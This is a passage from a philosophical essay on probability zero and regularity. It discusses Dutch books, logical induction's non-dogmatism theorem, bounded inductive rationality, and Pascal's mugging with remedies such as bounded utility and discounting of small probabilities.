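This is awkward for defenders who rely on betting arguments, because a betting argument also supports conditioning. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose the forecaster assigns a probability of 0.2 to an alarm this month, and 0.5 to the dam failing if the alarm sounds. Conditioning would set its credence in failure at 0.5 after an alarm, but the forecaster plans to set it at 0.3. A bettor who knows the plan sells the forecaster two tickets. One costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the dam fails, with a refund if there is no alarm. The other costs 4 cents and pays 20 cents if the alarm sounds. If it sounds, the bettor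 buys the first ticket back for 30 cents, which the forecaster now thinks is fair. The forecaster loses 4 cents whether or not the alarm sounds.

| | Ticket on failure | Ticket on alarm | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | −20 cents | +16 cents | −4 cents |
| No alarm | 0 | −4 cents | −4 cents |

Skyrms proved the converse, that a coherent agent is safe from such schemes if it conditions. These theorems assume that whatever the agent learns is true. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2023) drops that assumption, because people who use probabilities in science often become certain of falsehoods, as when a navigator misreads the distance to a landmark. Rescorla proves that conditioning is still the only rule that guards against a Dutch book in the situations he considers. A forecaster that misheard an alarm can lose every bet it makes about the alarm, but nobody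 can guarantee a profit by exploiting how it updates.

Defenders of regularity can avoid the conflict by applying it only to possibilities the agent has not yet ruled out. Easwaran notes that if learning that the alarm sounded rules out every possibility in which it did not, the agent can condition and still obey the rule. But then the forecaster that misheard the alarm also obeys the rule while giving away tickets on something true, so this version of regularity does not prevent the losses that made certainty look dangerous.

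Döring (2000), in *Conditional Probability and Dutch Books*, identifies a deeper conflict. We might want a set of probability axioms to meet three conditions:

1. A Dutch book theorem supports the axioms.
2. The axioms do not imply regularity, so agents can update by conditioning.
3. The axioms constrain probabilities that are conditional on an event of probability 0.

Döring's result is that no set of axioms meets all three.

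The dam example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the forecaster is certain that the dam will hold, but says that if it fails, there is a 0.9 probability that the town floods and a 0.9 probability that it stays dry. These numbers are absurd, since they add up to more than 1. A bettor can sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on each outcome for 90 cents, with refunds if the dam holds, and the forecaster loses 80 cents if the dam fails. To make the loss certain, the bettor must also take money when the dam holds. Lewis's scheme did this with the ticket on the alarm, but the equivalent here is a ticket on the dam's failure, for which the forecaster will pay nothing. The bettor is left with a weak Dutch book, in which the forecaster can lose but cannot gain. If weak Dutch books count against an agent, they also count against assigning zero probability to the dam's failure, and we get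 regularity, the requirement that every possible event have a probability above zero. If they don't, the argument fails to rule out the absurd numbers.

Critics of regularity usually give up the first condition. Hájek treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so axioms can constrain it directly even where the ratio would be 0 divided by 0. In *Staying Regular?* he acknowledges that zero probabilities cause problems for the usual definitions. If a dart has probability 0 of landing on a point, the ratio formula cannot assign probability 1 to its landing there given that it lands there. The usual definition of independence also makes every event of probability 0 independent of itself. Hájek concludes that Bayesians should revise these definitions, since regularity is untenable anyway. I see no problem with that for darts, but it means that betting arguments alone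 cannot support all the rules that an agent with such zero probabilities needs.

### Refusing bets that are worth nothing

The weak Dutch book against the dam forecaster depends on the forecaster giving away tickets for free. It expects to gain nothing from this, so it could refuse. Easwaran proposes that betting arguments should assume only that an agent accepts bets it considers favourable, and assume nothing about bets it considers exactly fair.

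This change does not prevent an ordinary Dutch book. The forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain paid $1.10 for two tickets that together return $1. If each ticket costs a cent less, the forecaster considers both bets favourable, yet it still pays $1.08 for a return of $1. The change does prevent a weak Dutch book, in which the forecaster can lose but never win. If the dam forecaster receives even a tenth of a cent for a ticket, it makes a profit when the dam holds.

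Pettigrew's version of the argument for regularity is harder to escape. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* faults credences that permit an agent to choose a dominated act, even if the agent happens to refuse it. Easwaran answers that an agent can consider more than expected value. Alongside its credences, it can keep a record of what it has not ruled out. When two options have the same expected value, the agent can use this record to reject one that could lose and could not win. Defenders of regularity who use infinitesimals cannot reply that every bet has an exactly fair price, because no amount of money equals an infinitesimal.

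Refusing free bets can also protect an agent when the number of tickets is infinite. If a forecaster assigns a credence of 0 to every exact water level and gives away a ticket on each, it is certain to owe $1, because the water must stand at some level. If it charges a positive price for each ticket, the buyer would have to pay an infinite total, since uncountably many positive amounts always add up to infinity. Charging does not help, however, in a lottery over all the whole numbers. A forecaster with a credence of 0 in each number will sell tickets for 25 cents, 12.5 cents, 6.25 cents and so on. It collects 50 cents in all and is certain to pay out $1. Some credences of 0 therefore lead to a sure loss, but only for a forecaster that can make infinitely many bets.

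Refusing free bets defeats the argument that assigning zero probability is irrational, but it gives the forecaster in the dam example little protection. As Easwaran grants, the forecaster still wants to sell tickets at any price above zero. A buyer can get 1,000 of them for a tenth of a cent each, so the forecaster's expected loss is only a dollar smaller than if it had given them away.

Easwaran discusses a more dramatic example from Williamson, in which an agent with a credence of 1 in some statement should be willing, for a penny, to accept torture if the statement is false. Easwaran replies that this would count equally against a credence just below 1, and that we should test such principles with small stakes. He is right that the example doesn't show that only certainty is reckless. Still, an agent that gives the dam's failure a probability of one in a million will not sell a ticket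 for a penny if it pays more than $10,000 when the dam fails, while an agent that gives it 0 will sell the ticket however large the payout.

Hájek's *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005) raises a separate objection to all betting arguments, including the ordinary one, which is that incoherent prices also allow sure gains. Someone who took the other side of both rain bets would lose 10 cents to the forecaster whatever the weather. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason not to be. Hájek answers the objection by considering bets that are fair or favourable, where the usual argument considers only fair ones. Coherent agents can then make sure gains too, for example by paying 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 whether or not it rains, but only incoherent agents face sure losses.

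The repair works just as well if we allow only favourable bets, not fair ones, since the 90-cent ticket is favourable. A critic of regularity can therefore accept the ordinary Dutch book argument, answer the objection about sure gains, and still reject the weak Dutch book.

### Dominated choices

The strongest reply to this view concerns choices in general. Hájek compares getting nothing with a gamble that pays a million dollars if a dart lands on one exact point. The gamble dominates, meaning that it cannot turn out worse and might turn out much better. But the two options have the same expected value because the point has probability 0, so expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average value to the agent, seems to treat them as equally good. Hájek thinks the gamble is plainly better and, like Easwaran, would use dominance to break the tie.

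*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that this solution violates Continuity, one of the axioms from which philosophers and economists usually derive expected utility theory. Continuity says that if *X* is better than *Y* and *Y* is better than *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, where *X* can be as likely as we wish but not certain. Kosonen's example uses a fair coin tossed forever.

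| Option | If every toss lands heads (probability 0) | Otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| *Y* | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| *Z* | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

By dominance, *X* is better than *Y*, and *Y* is better than *Z*. A gamble that gives *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise has an expected value of −$10 × (1 − *p*), which is below zero for every *p* less than 1, even at odds of a million to one in favour of *X*. The expected value of *Y* is exactly zero, so no such gamble is better than *Y*, and Continuity fails.

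An agent with zero credence in something possible must therefore permit dominated choices or give up Continuity. Infinitesimals do not remove the problem if they only break ties, because the gamble still comes out worse than *Y*. A critic could also restrict dominance to states with positive probability, as many versions of the principle do. That restores consistency by declaring the dominated choice acceptable, which was the point in dispute. Continuity is a less obvious requirement than dominance, so giving it up may be easier to accept, although Kosonen notes arguments that agents who violate it can be led through a series of choices to a sure loss.

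If there are too many outcomes to list, as with the endless coin tosses, every agent that gives them ordinary probabilities faces some problem of this kind. If there are finitely many, an agent that obeys regularity avoids such problems. It gives every outcome a positive probability, so an option that is never worse and sometimes better always has the higher expected value, and dominance and expected utility agree. The forecaster that gives the dam's failure a credence of 0 could therefore have avoided Kosonen's problem with a credence of one in a million.

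Breaking ties by dominance also does little to protect someone who lives below the dam. The forecaster would accept free flood insurance, because the policy might pay out and would cost nothing. But if the policy cost a cent, neither option would dominate the other, and the forecaster would decline the insurance.

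## The view that a forecaster should be judged by what bounded traders can win over time

The arguments for and against regularity concern a forecaster's credences at a single moment, and they allow the bettor any combination of bets that makes the forecaster lose, however hard it is to find. Every real forecaster fails by that standard, because nobody has worked out every provable statement. A more forgiving test admits only bettors with limited computing power and lets them trade day after day. The forecaster passes if none of them can win without limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a test of this kind and proved that a computer program can pass it. A forecaster that passes may give an unrefuted statement a credence of 0 on some days, but its credence cannot converge to 0.

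### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the test for mathematics, where a forecaster can have all the data and still be uncertain, for example about whether the 300-digit number is prime.

On each day *n*, the forecaster posts a price between 0 and 1 for every statement in a formal language and will buy or sell at that price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and $0 if it is false. A slow mechanical process publishes theorems. On day *n* it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The forecaster's task is to price statements sensibly long before the process reaches them.

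A trader is a program that reads the prices up to and including today's and places orders. It is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents, when the statement is true, and selling at 50 cents or above, when it is false. If its orders change continuously, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

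The test also needs a way to value shares in statements that nobody has proved or refuted. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every statement. It is plausible on day *n* if it obeys the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with every theorem published so far. If *T*ᵢ stands for everything the trader gained and gave up on day *i*, in cash and shares, then *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) is what its holdings are worth on day *n* in world *W*. The trader exploits the forecaster if the set of values

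{ *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* is any day and *W* is plausible on day *n* }

is bounded below but not bounded above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the forecaster. A forecaster that meets it is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader can plausibly be down is $4.50, at the end of day 9. From day 10 onwards the statement is true in every plausible world, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day. It has risked only $4.50 and its winnings grow without limit, so it exploits the forecaster.

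This is a much weaker requirement than freedom from Dutch books. A forecaster can lose 10 cents on rain tickets a million times and still pass, as long as the losses eventually stop. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every statement at 0 on day 23 and recover on day 24. A trader who took a billion free shares on day 23 would gain at most a billion dollars, which is a bounded amount.

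The proof that some program meets the criterion has two parts. First, for any single trader, the forecaster can search for prices at which that trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from its orders for day *n* in any world. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist. The trader's total gain over all days is then limited to $1. Second, the forecaster combines all the efficient traders into one firm, adding more each day. It gives each a budget and assigns smaller and smaller weights, so that their combined losses stay bounded. If any one trader could win without limit, the firm could too. But the forecaster sets its prices against the firm, which can therefore never gain more than $1, so no trader in it can exploit the forecaster.

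### A trader that buys as the price falls

In a logical inductor, the price of each statement converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 30 and 40 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices also obey the rules of probability, because traders could exploit violations in a similar way. The limiting price is $1 for every provable statement and $0 for every refutable one.

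Under the non-dogmatism theorem, a statement's limiting price is above 0 if the axioms do not refute it and below 1 if they do not prove it.

The proof uses a trading strategy. Suppose the axioms do not refute some statement, but its price still falls towards 0. A trader starts with $1 and buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on.

| Shares bought | Price of the latest share, at most | Total spent, at most | Net value if the statement is false, at least | Net value if the statement is true, at least |
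|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $0.75 | −$0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $0.125 | $0.875 | −$0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | $0.00098 | $0.999 | −$0.999 | $9.001 |
| *k* | 2⁻ᵏ | 1 − 2⁻ᵏ | −(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) | *k* − 1 + 2⁻ᵏ |

The trader never spends more than $1, so it cannot lose more than $1 in any world. If the price goes to 0, it passes every threshold, and the number of shares grows without limit. Since the axioms do not refute the statement, there is always a plausible world where it is true and each share is worth $1. The plausible value of the trader's holdings is therefore bounded below but not above. The criterion forbids this, so the price cannot go to 0. If the price levelled off at 10 cents and never fell below that, the trader would stop after three shares and could not exploit the forecaster.

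To satisfy the continuity requirement, the actual trader makes each purchase gradually, for example by buying the first share as the price falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A similar trader sells shares if the price approaches 1.

Unlike an agent that updates by conditioning, a logical inductor can give a claim a credence of 0 one day and raise it later, because it sets new prices each day in response to the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore reject Cromwell's rule as a constraint on each day's credences but keep a version of it for the limiting credences.

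### Gains that nobody collects

Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is an example for the standard axioms of set theory. If a forecaster's price for such a statement goes to 0, the trader spends up to $1 and accumulates shares that never pay. The forecaster comes out ahead in cash, but the trader still counts as exploiting it because the definition includes what the shares would be worth in a world that nobody has ruled out.

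Garrabrant and colleagues have a good reason for valuing shares that never pay. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two statements is true but do not settle which. A trader buys 10 shares in the first at 20 cents and 10 in the second at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process has published that theorem, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The forecaster's prices contradict each other, but a definition that counted only cash payments would miss the contradiction. Programs that look for such contradictions can also test language models' forecasts.

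A critic can accept that example without accepting the non-dogmatism theorem. The trader in the example is ahead in every plausible world, as in a Dutch book. The trader in the non-dogmatism proof is ahead only in the worlds where the statement is true and loses its money in the rest. This is closer to a weak Dutch book, although the forecaster can gain a little. Under the definition, an unlimited possible loss counts as exploitation even when the forecaster is certain that it will not happen. Someone who thinks a coherent zero is harmless will object to this definition, as they did to Shimony's.

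The disputed part of the definition also matters for an odd set of statements. If a statement is provable, the rules of probability already require its limiting price to be 1. Non-dogmatism adds a constraint only for statements that the axioms leave open, and bets on those never pay out. A defender could reply that a forecaster should avoid certainty because no one can tell in advance which statements these are. That is sensible advice about the price on any particular day, but the theorem is only about the limit.

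A better defence than the trade is, once again, that positive limiting prices are useful for learning. If a statement's limiting price is above 0, the forecaster can condition on the statement, and so can take on a new axiom and still have well-defined credences. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to infinite lists of axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with what the forecaster already accepts, the limiting price of "the first *n* axioms are all true" stays above some fixed positive number, however large *n* is. If the forecaster instead had independent 50–50 credences in the axioms, the probability that the first *n* are all true would shrink to 0 as *n* grows. The same theorems let a logical inductor predict a stream of data, with undefined symbols standing for the bits it has not yet seen.

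The criterion has more practical force for events that recur, because the trader actually gets paid. Suppose a fixed share *p* of a sequence of statements turns out to be true, and no efficient method, even one that can see the forecaster's prices, picks out a group with a different share. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches *p*. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying below *p* or selling above it. They proved this for mathematical statements, but note that the framework can incorporate observations, such as the bits of a webcam image.

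If the result carries over to dams, and 2 in 100 fail each year in no predictable pattern, a forecaster that keeps selling tickets for a tenth of a cent will fail the test. A trader that buys one ticket a year pays 10 cents a century and collects about $2. The forecaster takes an ordinary expected loss on each ticket, and its total loss grows without limit as it sells more. This argument doesn't depend on what would have happened in hypothetical worlds.

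### How small the limit can be, and how late it comes

Non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price above 0 without saying how far above. A second theorem gives a lower bound that depends on the statement's complexity, κ, which is roughly the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the statement. If the axioms do not refute a statement φ, its limiting price is at least

*C* × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where *C* is a positive constant that is the same for every statement. If the axioms do not prove φ, the limiting price is at most 1 minus that amount. Each extra bit of complexity halves the bound, so ten more bits divide it by 1,024.

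The bound is higher for simpler statements, as most scientists would want, but it is far too low to protect anyone who sells tickets. A forecaster could satisfy it and still sell them for almost nothing. For a statement with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ times *C*, and the theorem gives no value for *C*.

The bound also applies only in the limit. On any particular day the price may be 0, and there is no general way to calculate when a bad price will have corrected itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a neat argument. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and any margin, and compute a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. Then we could find out whether an arbitrary statement is provable by running two searches at once:

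- One search looks for a proof.
- The other looks for a margin, and a day later than the program's date for it, on which the price is still outside the margin.

If the statement is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is not provable, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. The two searches together would therefore decide whether the statement is provable. No program can do this for every statement when the axioms are strong enough to describe computation, so no program can compute the dates.

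A forecaster can thus satisfy the criterion and still give a true statement too low a probability for longer than anyone can calculate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The criterion is almost no help to someone deciding whether to trust this year's forecast about a dam.

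### The limiting prices fail the test

The limiting prices are what a logical inductor would believe after thinking forever. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 forum post, argues that a forecaster that posted the same prices every day would fail the criterion, even if they were the limiting prices.

The argument uses statements of the form "the first *m* bits of this unknown string are …". For *m* = 10 there are 1,024 such statements, and exactly one is true. Their prices must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the contradiction, so at least one statement costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. Each day a trader sells its holdings and spends $1 on the next statement in the list. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheap statement, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and at *m* =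 20 it buys over a million. The best plausible value of the trader's holdings therefore has no upper bound, while the worst is −$1.

This argument casts doubt on the definition of exploitation, but it does not show that a logical inductor is exploitable. The inductor's prices keep moving, so the trader cannot count on selling at the price it paid. No program could post the limiting prices either, since they would separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which no program can do. Still, it seems strange that the limiting beliefs should fail a test of rationality that the cruder beliefs before them pass. The post's author thinks the criterion is too strong, and that it seems to constrain what the traders do on the way to the limit instead of the limit itself.

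*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways to weaken the definition, one of which is to require that the trader's holdings grow towards infinity in some world. The trader in the argument would not qualify, because it is usually down $1 and only occasionally far ahead, but a commenter on the post sketches one that would. It spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the *n*th of a series of increasingly demanding statements, chosen so that the *n*th costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and its winnings grow without limit if all the statements are true. If that sketch is right, no fixed set of prices passes the weaker test either. The commenter also points out that one of the post's examples uses combinations of statements that cannot all be true together, though using other statements would fix it.

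The other suggestion is to count a trader's gains only if the set of worlds where they are unlimited has positive probability. If that probability is the forecaster's own, the non-dogmatism proof fails, because a forecaster whose credence in a statement goes to 0 also gives probability 0 to the worlds where the trader wins. The theorem can be preserved only if the probability comes from elsewhere and is already positive for the statement. The trade then could not be an independent argument for treating the statement as possible.

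An unpublished proposal uses a weaker criterion that some fixed sets of prices can meet. Its proponent recalls a theorem that if a pricing method meets the weaker criterion whatever theorems the process publishes, it also meets the original one. No proof has been published. If the theorem holds, the choice between the two criteria makes little difference to which general-purpose methods pass, and the result about limiting prices is puzzling but not damaging.

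### Hypotheses that must deliver

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid the problem of uncollected gains by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives. For each in a series of decisions, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

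The agent consults a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

1. Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises on those tests must fall without limit.

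Suppose that in each round the agent can either sell a ticket on a dam or refuse and get a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Selling brings 0.501 if the dam holds and 0 if it fails. Since 2% of such dams fail, unpredictably, the average reward from selling is 0.98 × 0.501, or about 0.491. An agent that always sells and estimates 0.501 breaks the first condition. If it always sells and estimates 0.491, it breaks the second, because the hypothesis "refuse, and get 0.5" always predicts a higher reward and is always exactly right. To meet both conditions, the agent must end up refusing in almost every round.

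Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those guarantees. They describe this as immunity, in the limit, to schemes for extracting money, including Dutch books. They prove that such agents exist by using an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the reward it promised out of its wealth and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money.

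On this theory, certainty is a fault when it reduces what the agent earns. A ticket on a statement that nobody can ever settle pays nothing in any round, so an agent could value it at 0 forever without breaking either condition. The theory therefore has no counterpart to non-dogmatism about such statements. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent's estimates fit together as probabilities should. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could.

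The agent also has to learn about rare disasters by risking them. The hypothesis "sell, and get 0.501" always promises more than 0.5, so the agent must keep testing it, though it can test less and less often. There is a better than even chance that the first 30 tests will all go well, which would make the hypothesis look reliable. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can't lose much in any single test. The theory doesn't offer that reassurance for an agent that could lose everything in one round.

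## The view that ignoring remote possibilities protects an agent

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's agent never earns more than 1 in a round, so nobody can tempt it with a vast prize. But an agent that gives every possibility some positive probability, and places no limit on how much an outcome can be worth, may hand its money to a stranger who promises a large enough reward. Some philosophers conclude that an agent should treat very remote possibilities as impossible, a practice that defenders of regularity want to ban.

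### Pascal's mugging

The problem comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if refused. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, made it a dialogue with numbers. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. It holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 util. The mugger claims to be able to produce any number of happy days by magic. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

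10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 utils,

so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal paid too much for a ticket on a remote event, whereas the dam forecaster sold such tickets for too little. Pascal's purchase is not a Dutch book, because he gains enormously if the mugger is honest. He still has an expected loss if the true probability of that is below one in 10¹⁸, and the mugger presumably knows that it is. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. But this mugger needs very little knowledge, since anyone can make the same promise. If Pascal grows more suspicious after the magic fails to arrive, the next mugger can promise a larger reward.

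The mugging works only under two assumptions. The first is that value has no upper limit. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. The second is that Pascal's credence falls more slowly than the promised reward grows. At first this assumption does not hold. Pascal gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, but when the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. The mugger's claim to have magic powers removes that doubt. An agent that rejects either assumption can therefore obey regularity and still keep its wallet.

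### Limits on value

A utility function is bounded if no outcome is worth more than some fixed amount *U*. An agent with a bounded utility function gives up something worth *c* for a chance at a prize only if its credence that it will get the prize is above *c*/*U*. Suppose Pascal thinks that no future is worth more than a million happy days. The mugger's offer then has an expected value of at most a ten-billionth of a util, so Pascal keeps his wallet without treating anything as impossible.

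*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that nobody knows where to set the limit. The mugging still works if the limit is too high, but if it is too low, an immortal agent might one day reach it, find every further action equally worthless and stop moving. The second worry assumes that the agent can reach the limit, but a bounded function can keep rising towards its limit without ever reaching it, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises towards 1. A longer happy life would then always be better, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

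Kosonen points out that the axioms behind expected utility theory also favour a limit on utility. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ utils if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible value of *n* adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Any gamble with even a tiny chance of playing the game also has infinite expected utility. But the Continuity axiom requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is worse than the middle one. If the best option is the St. Petersburg game, no such gamble exists. Kosonen adds that agents with unbounded utility are also open to money pumps.

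Limiting how much value an agent can assign to outcomes creates other problems. Kosonen shows that if the total good is the sum of everyone's well-being, an agent that maximises a bounded function of it will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a bounded agent can also still give overwhelming weight to small changes in probability. Suppose the future will be either dreadful or wonderful, with utilities close to the limits of −100 and 100. The function is almost flat there, so a modest but certain improvement might add only a trillionth of a util. Moving one ten-billionth of probability from the dreadful future to the wonderful one would add 20,000 times as much. The agent would therefore hand its wallet to a mugger who convinced it that he had even that small an influence.

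### Probabilities that shrink with the promise

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's post that people should give lower credences to larger claims. If one person could decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, almost everyone would be among the 20 quadrillion, and the chance of being the one who decides would be about one in 20 quadrillion, which cancels the size of the stakes. If Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver *N* happy days is 0.1/*N*, his expected gain is a tenth of a happy day whatever *N* is, so no promise is large enough to justify handing over his wallet.

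The credence has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and Yudkowsky worried that standard ways of favouring simple hypotheses do not achieve this. They halve a hypothesis's probability with each extra bit needed to describe it. If the stranger's threat takes 1,000 bits to describe, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. But some gigantic numbers have short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and the threat involves an even larger number of people, 3↑↑↑↑3. The lower bound on a logical inductor's limiting prices also halves with each bit of complexity, so combining those prices with unbounded utility would recreate the problem. Yudkowsky was concerned that an AI reasoning this way would act on the calculation, whereas a person would dismiss the threat.

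Hanson's penalty may also be too severe. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it could count against claims that are probable enough to act on. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of climate change. Preventing it might affect trillions of future people, so under the penalty we would start at odds of around a trillion to one against being able to do anything about it. A credence that low is still far better than a credence of zero, which evidence cannot raise.

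### Rounding to zero

A blunter defence is to ignore every probability below some threshold when making decisions. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in 2019 as "Nicolausian discounting", named after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. He argues that people live only once, so they should avoid a choice that will probably make their life go badly, even if a remote chance of something wonderful gives it the higher expected value. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Monton bases his threshold on the $50 he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the game's expected value, so paying $50 implies that he ignores everything after the fiftieth toss, which puts his threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion. Pascal's credence in the mugger was one in 10 quadrillion, so under Monton's rule he would keep his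 wallet. Razdan proposes a similar cutoff for AI agents in *Bounding the Long Tail*.

But an agent that won't buy a ticket at any price because it treats the event as impossible will also sell that ticket for almost nothing. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit this with a 20-sided die. An agent that ignores probabilities of 1/20 or less is offered a bet in which it wins a cent if the die shows 1 to 19 and loses a dollar if it shows 20. The agent accepts because it considers only the cent, but it loses about 4 cents a roll on average. Unless something caps the stake, the other player can replace the dollar with everything the agent owns. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calls this a money pump, but the agent has a 36% chance of getting through 20 rolls without rolling a 20, so its loss is expected rather than certain, like the dam forecaster's.

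Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also produce a sure loss. Suppose exactly one of a lottery's 1,000 tickets will win, and each has a 0.001 probability of winning. An agent that ignores probabilities below 0.002 treats each ticket as certain to lose, so it is willing to promise a stranger, for free, $1 if that ticket wins. If the stranger collects all 1,000 promises, the agent must pay $1 whichever ticket wins. Refusing free bets would hardly help, because the agent would also sell the promises for a hundredth of a cent each. It would then collect 10 cents and pay out $1, for a net loss of 90 cents.

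The agent's credences break the addition rule because its credences for the thousand tickets add up to 0, yet it gives 1 to the statement that one of them will win. An agent that is certain that ticket 7 will win avoids this Dutch book, for the same reason as the forecaster that backs horse 7, although its credences are much further from the truth. An agent that rounds for safety can be easier to exploit than a dogmatist, since the stranger can exploit it without any information about the draw.

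One repair is to apply the threshold to the agent's whole position. After giving away one promise, the agent has a 0.001 chance of owing a dollar, which it ignores. A second promise would raise the chance to 0.002, which is no longer below the threshold, so the agent refuses. People already reason this way about seatbelts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, and suggests that we wear seatbelts as a policy towards that total risk instead of recalculating for each drive.

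Kosonen discusses more careful versions of rounding. Under Tail Discounting, an agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Under Stochastic Discounting, an agent ignores a very good outcome if the probability of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and a very bad outcome if the probability of doing at least that badly is below it. Neither rule treats all 1,000 tickets as losers when applied to the lottery as a whole. Kosonen shows that both rules still violate axioms of expected utility theory, which exposes agents who follow them to money pumps.

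### Kosonen's money pumps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's version of the test, the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, so that the exploiter doesn't know more than the agent does.

One of Kosonen's money pumps uses a violation of Continuity. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 0.02 and holds a ticket with a 0.019999 chance of winning $1,000. The agent values this ticket at nothing but would value one with a 0.02 chance at $20. It will therefore pay an exploiter $10 to exchange the first ticket for the second, although the extra chance adds only a tenth of a cent in expected value.

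If the agent also ignores a probability of exactly 0.02, the jump only moves to just above 0.02. The agent could also shrink probabilities slightly above the threshold, which would lower the price it pays, but a larger prize would raise the price again. Kosonen does not regard this money pump as decisive, because the agent gets a slightly better chance for its money.

She considers the pump for Independence much more damaging. Independence says that if *A* is better than *B*, then a given chance of *A*, with *C* otherwise, is better than the same chance of *B*, with *C* otherwise. Kosonen's example uses Stochastic Discounting with a threshold of 0.02 and these three prospects:

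- *A*: nothing, for certain.
- *B*: an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- *C*: $1, for certain.

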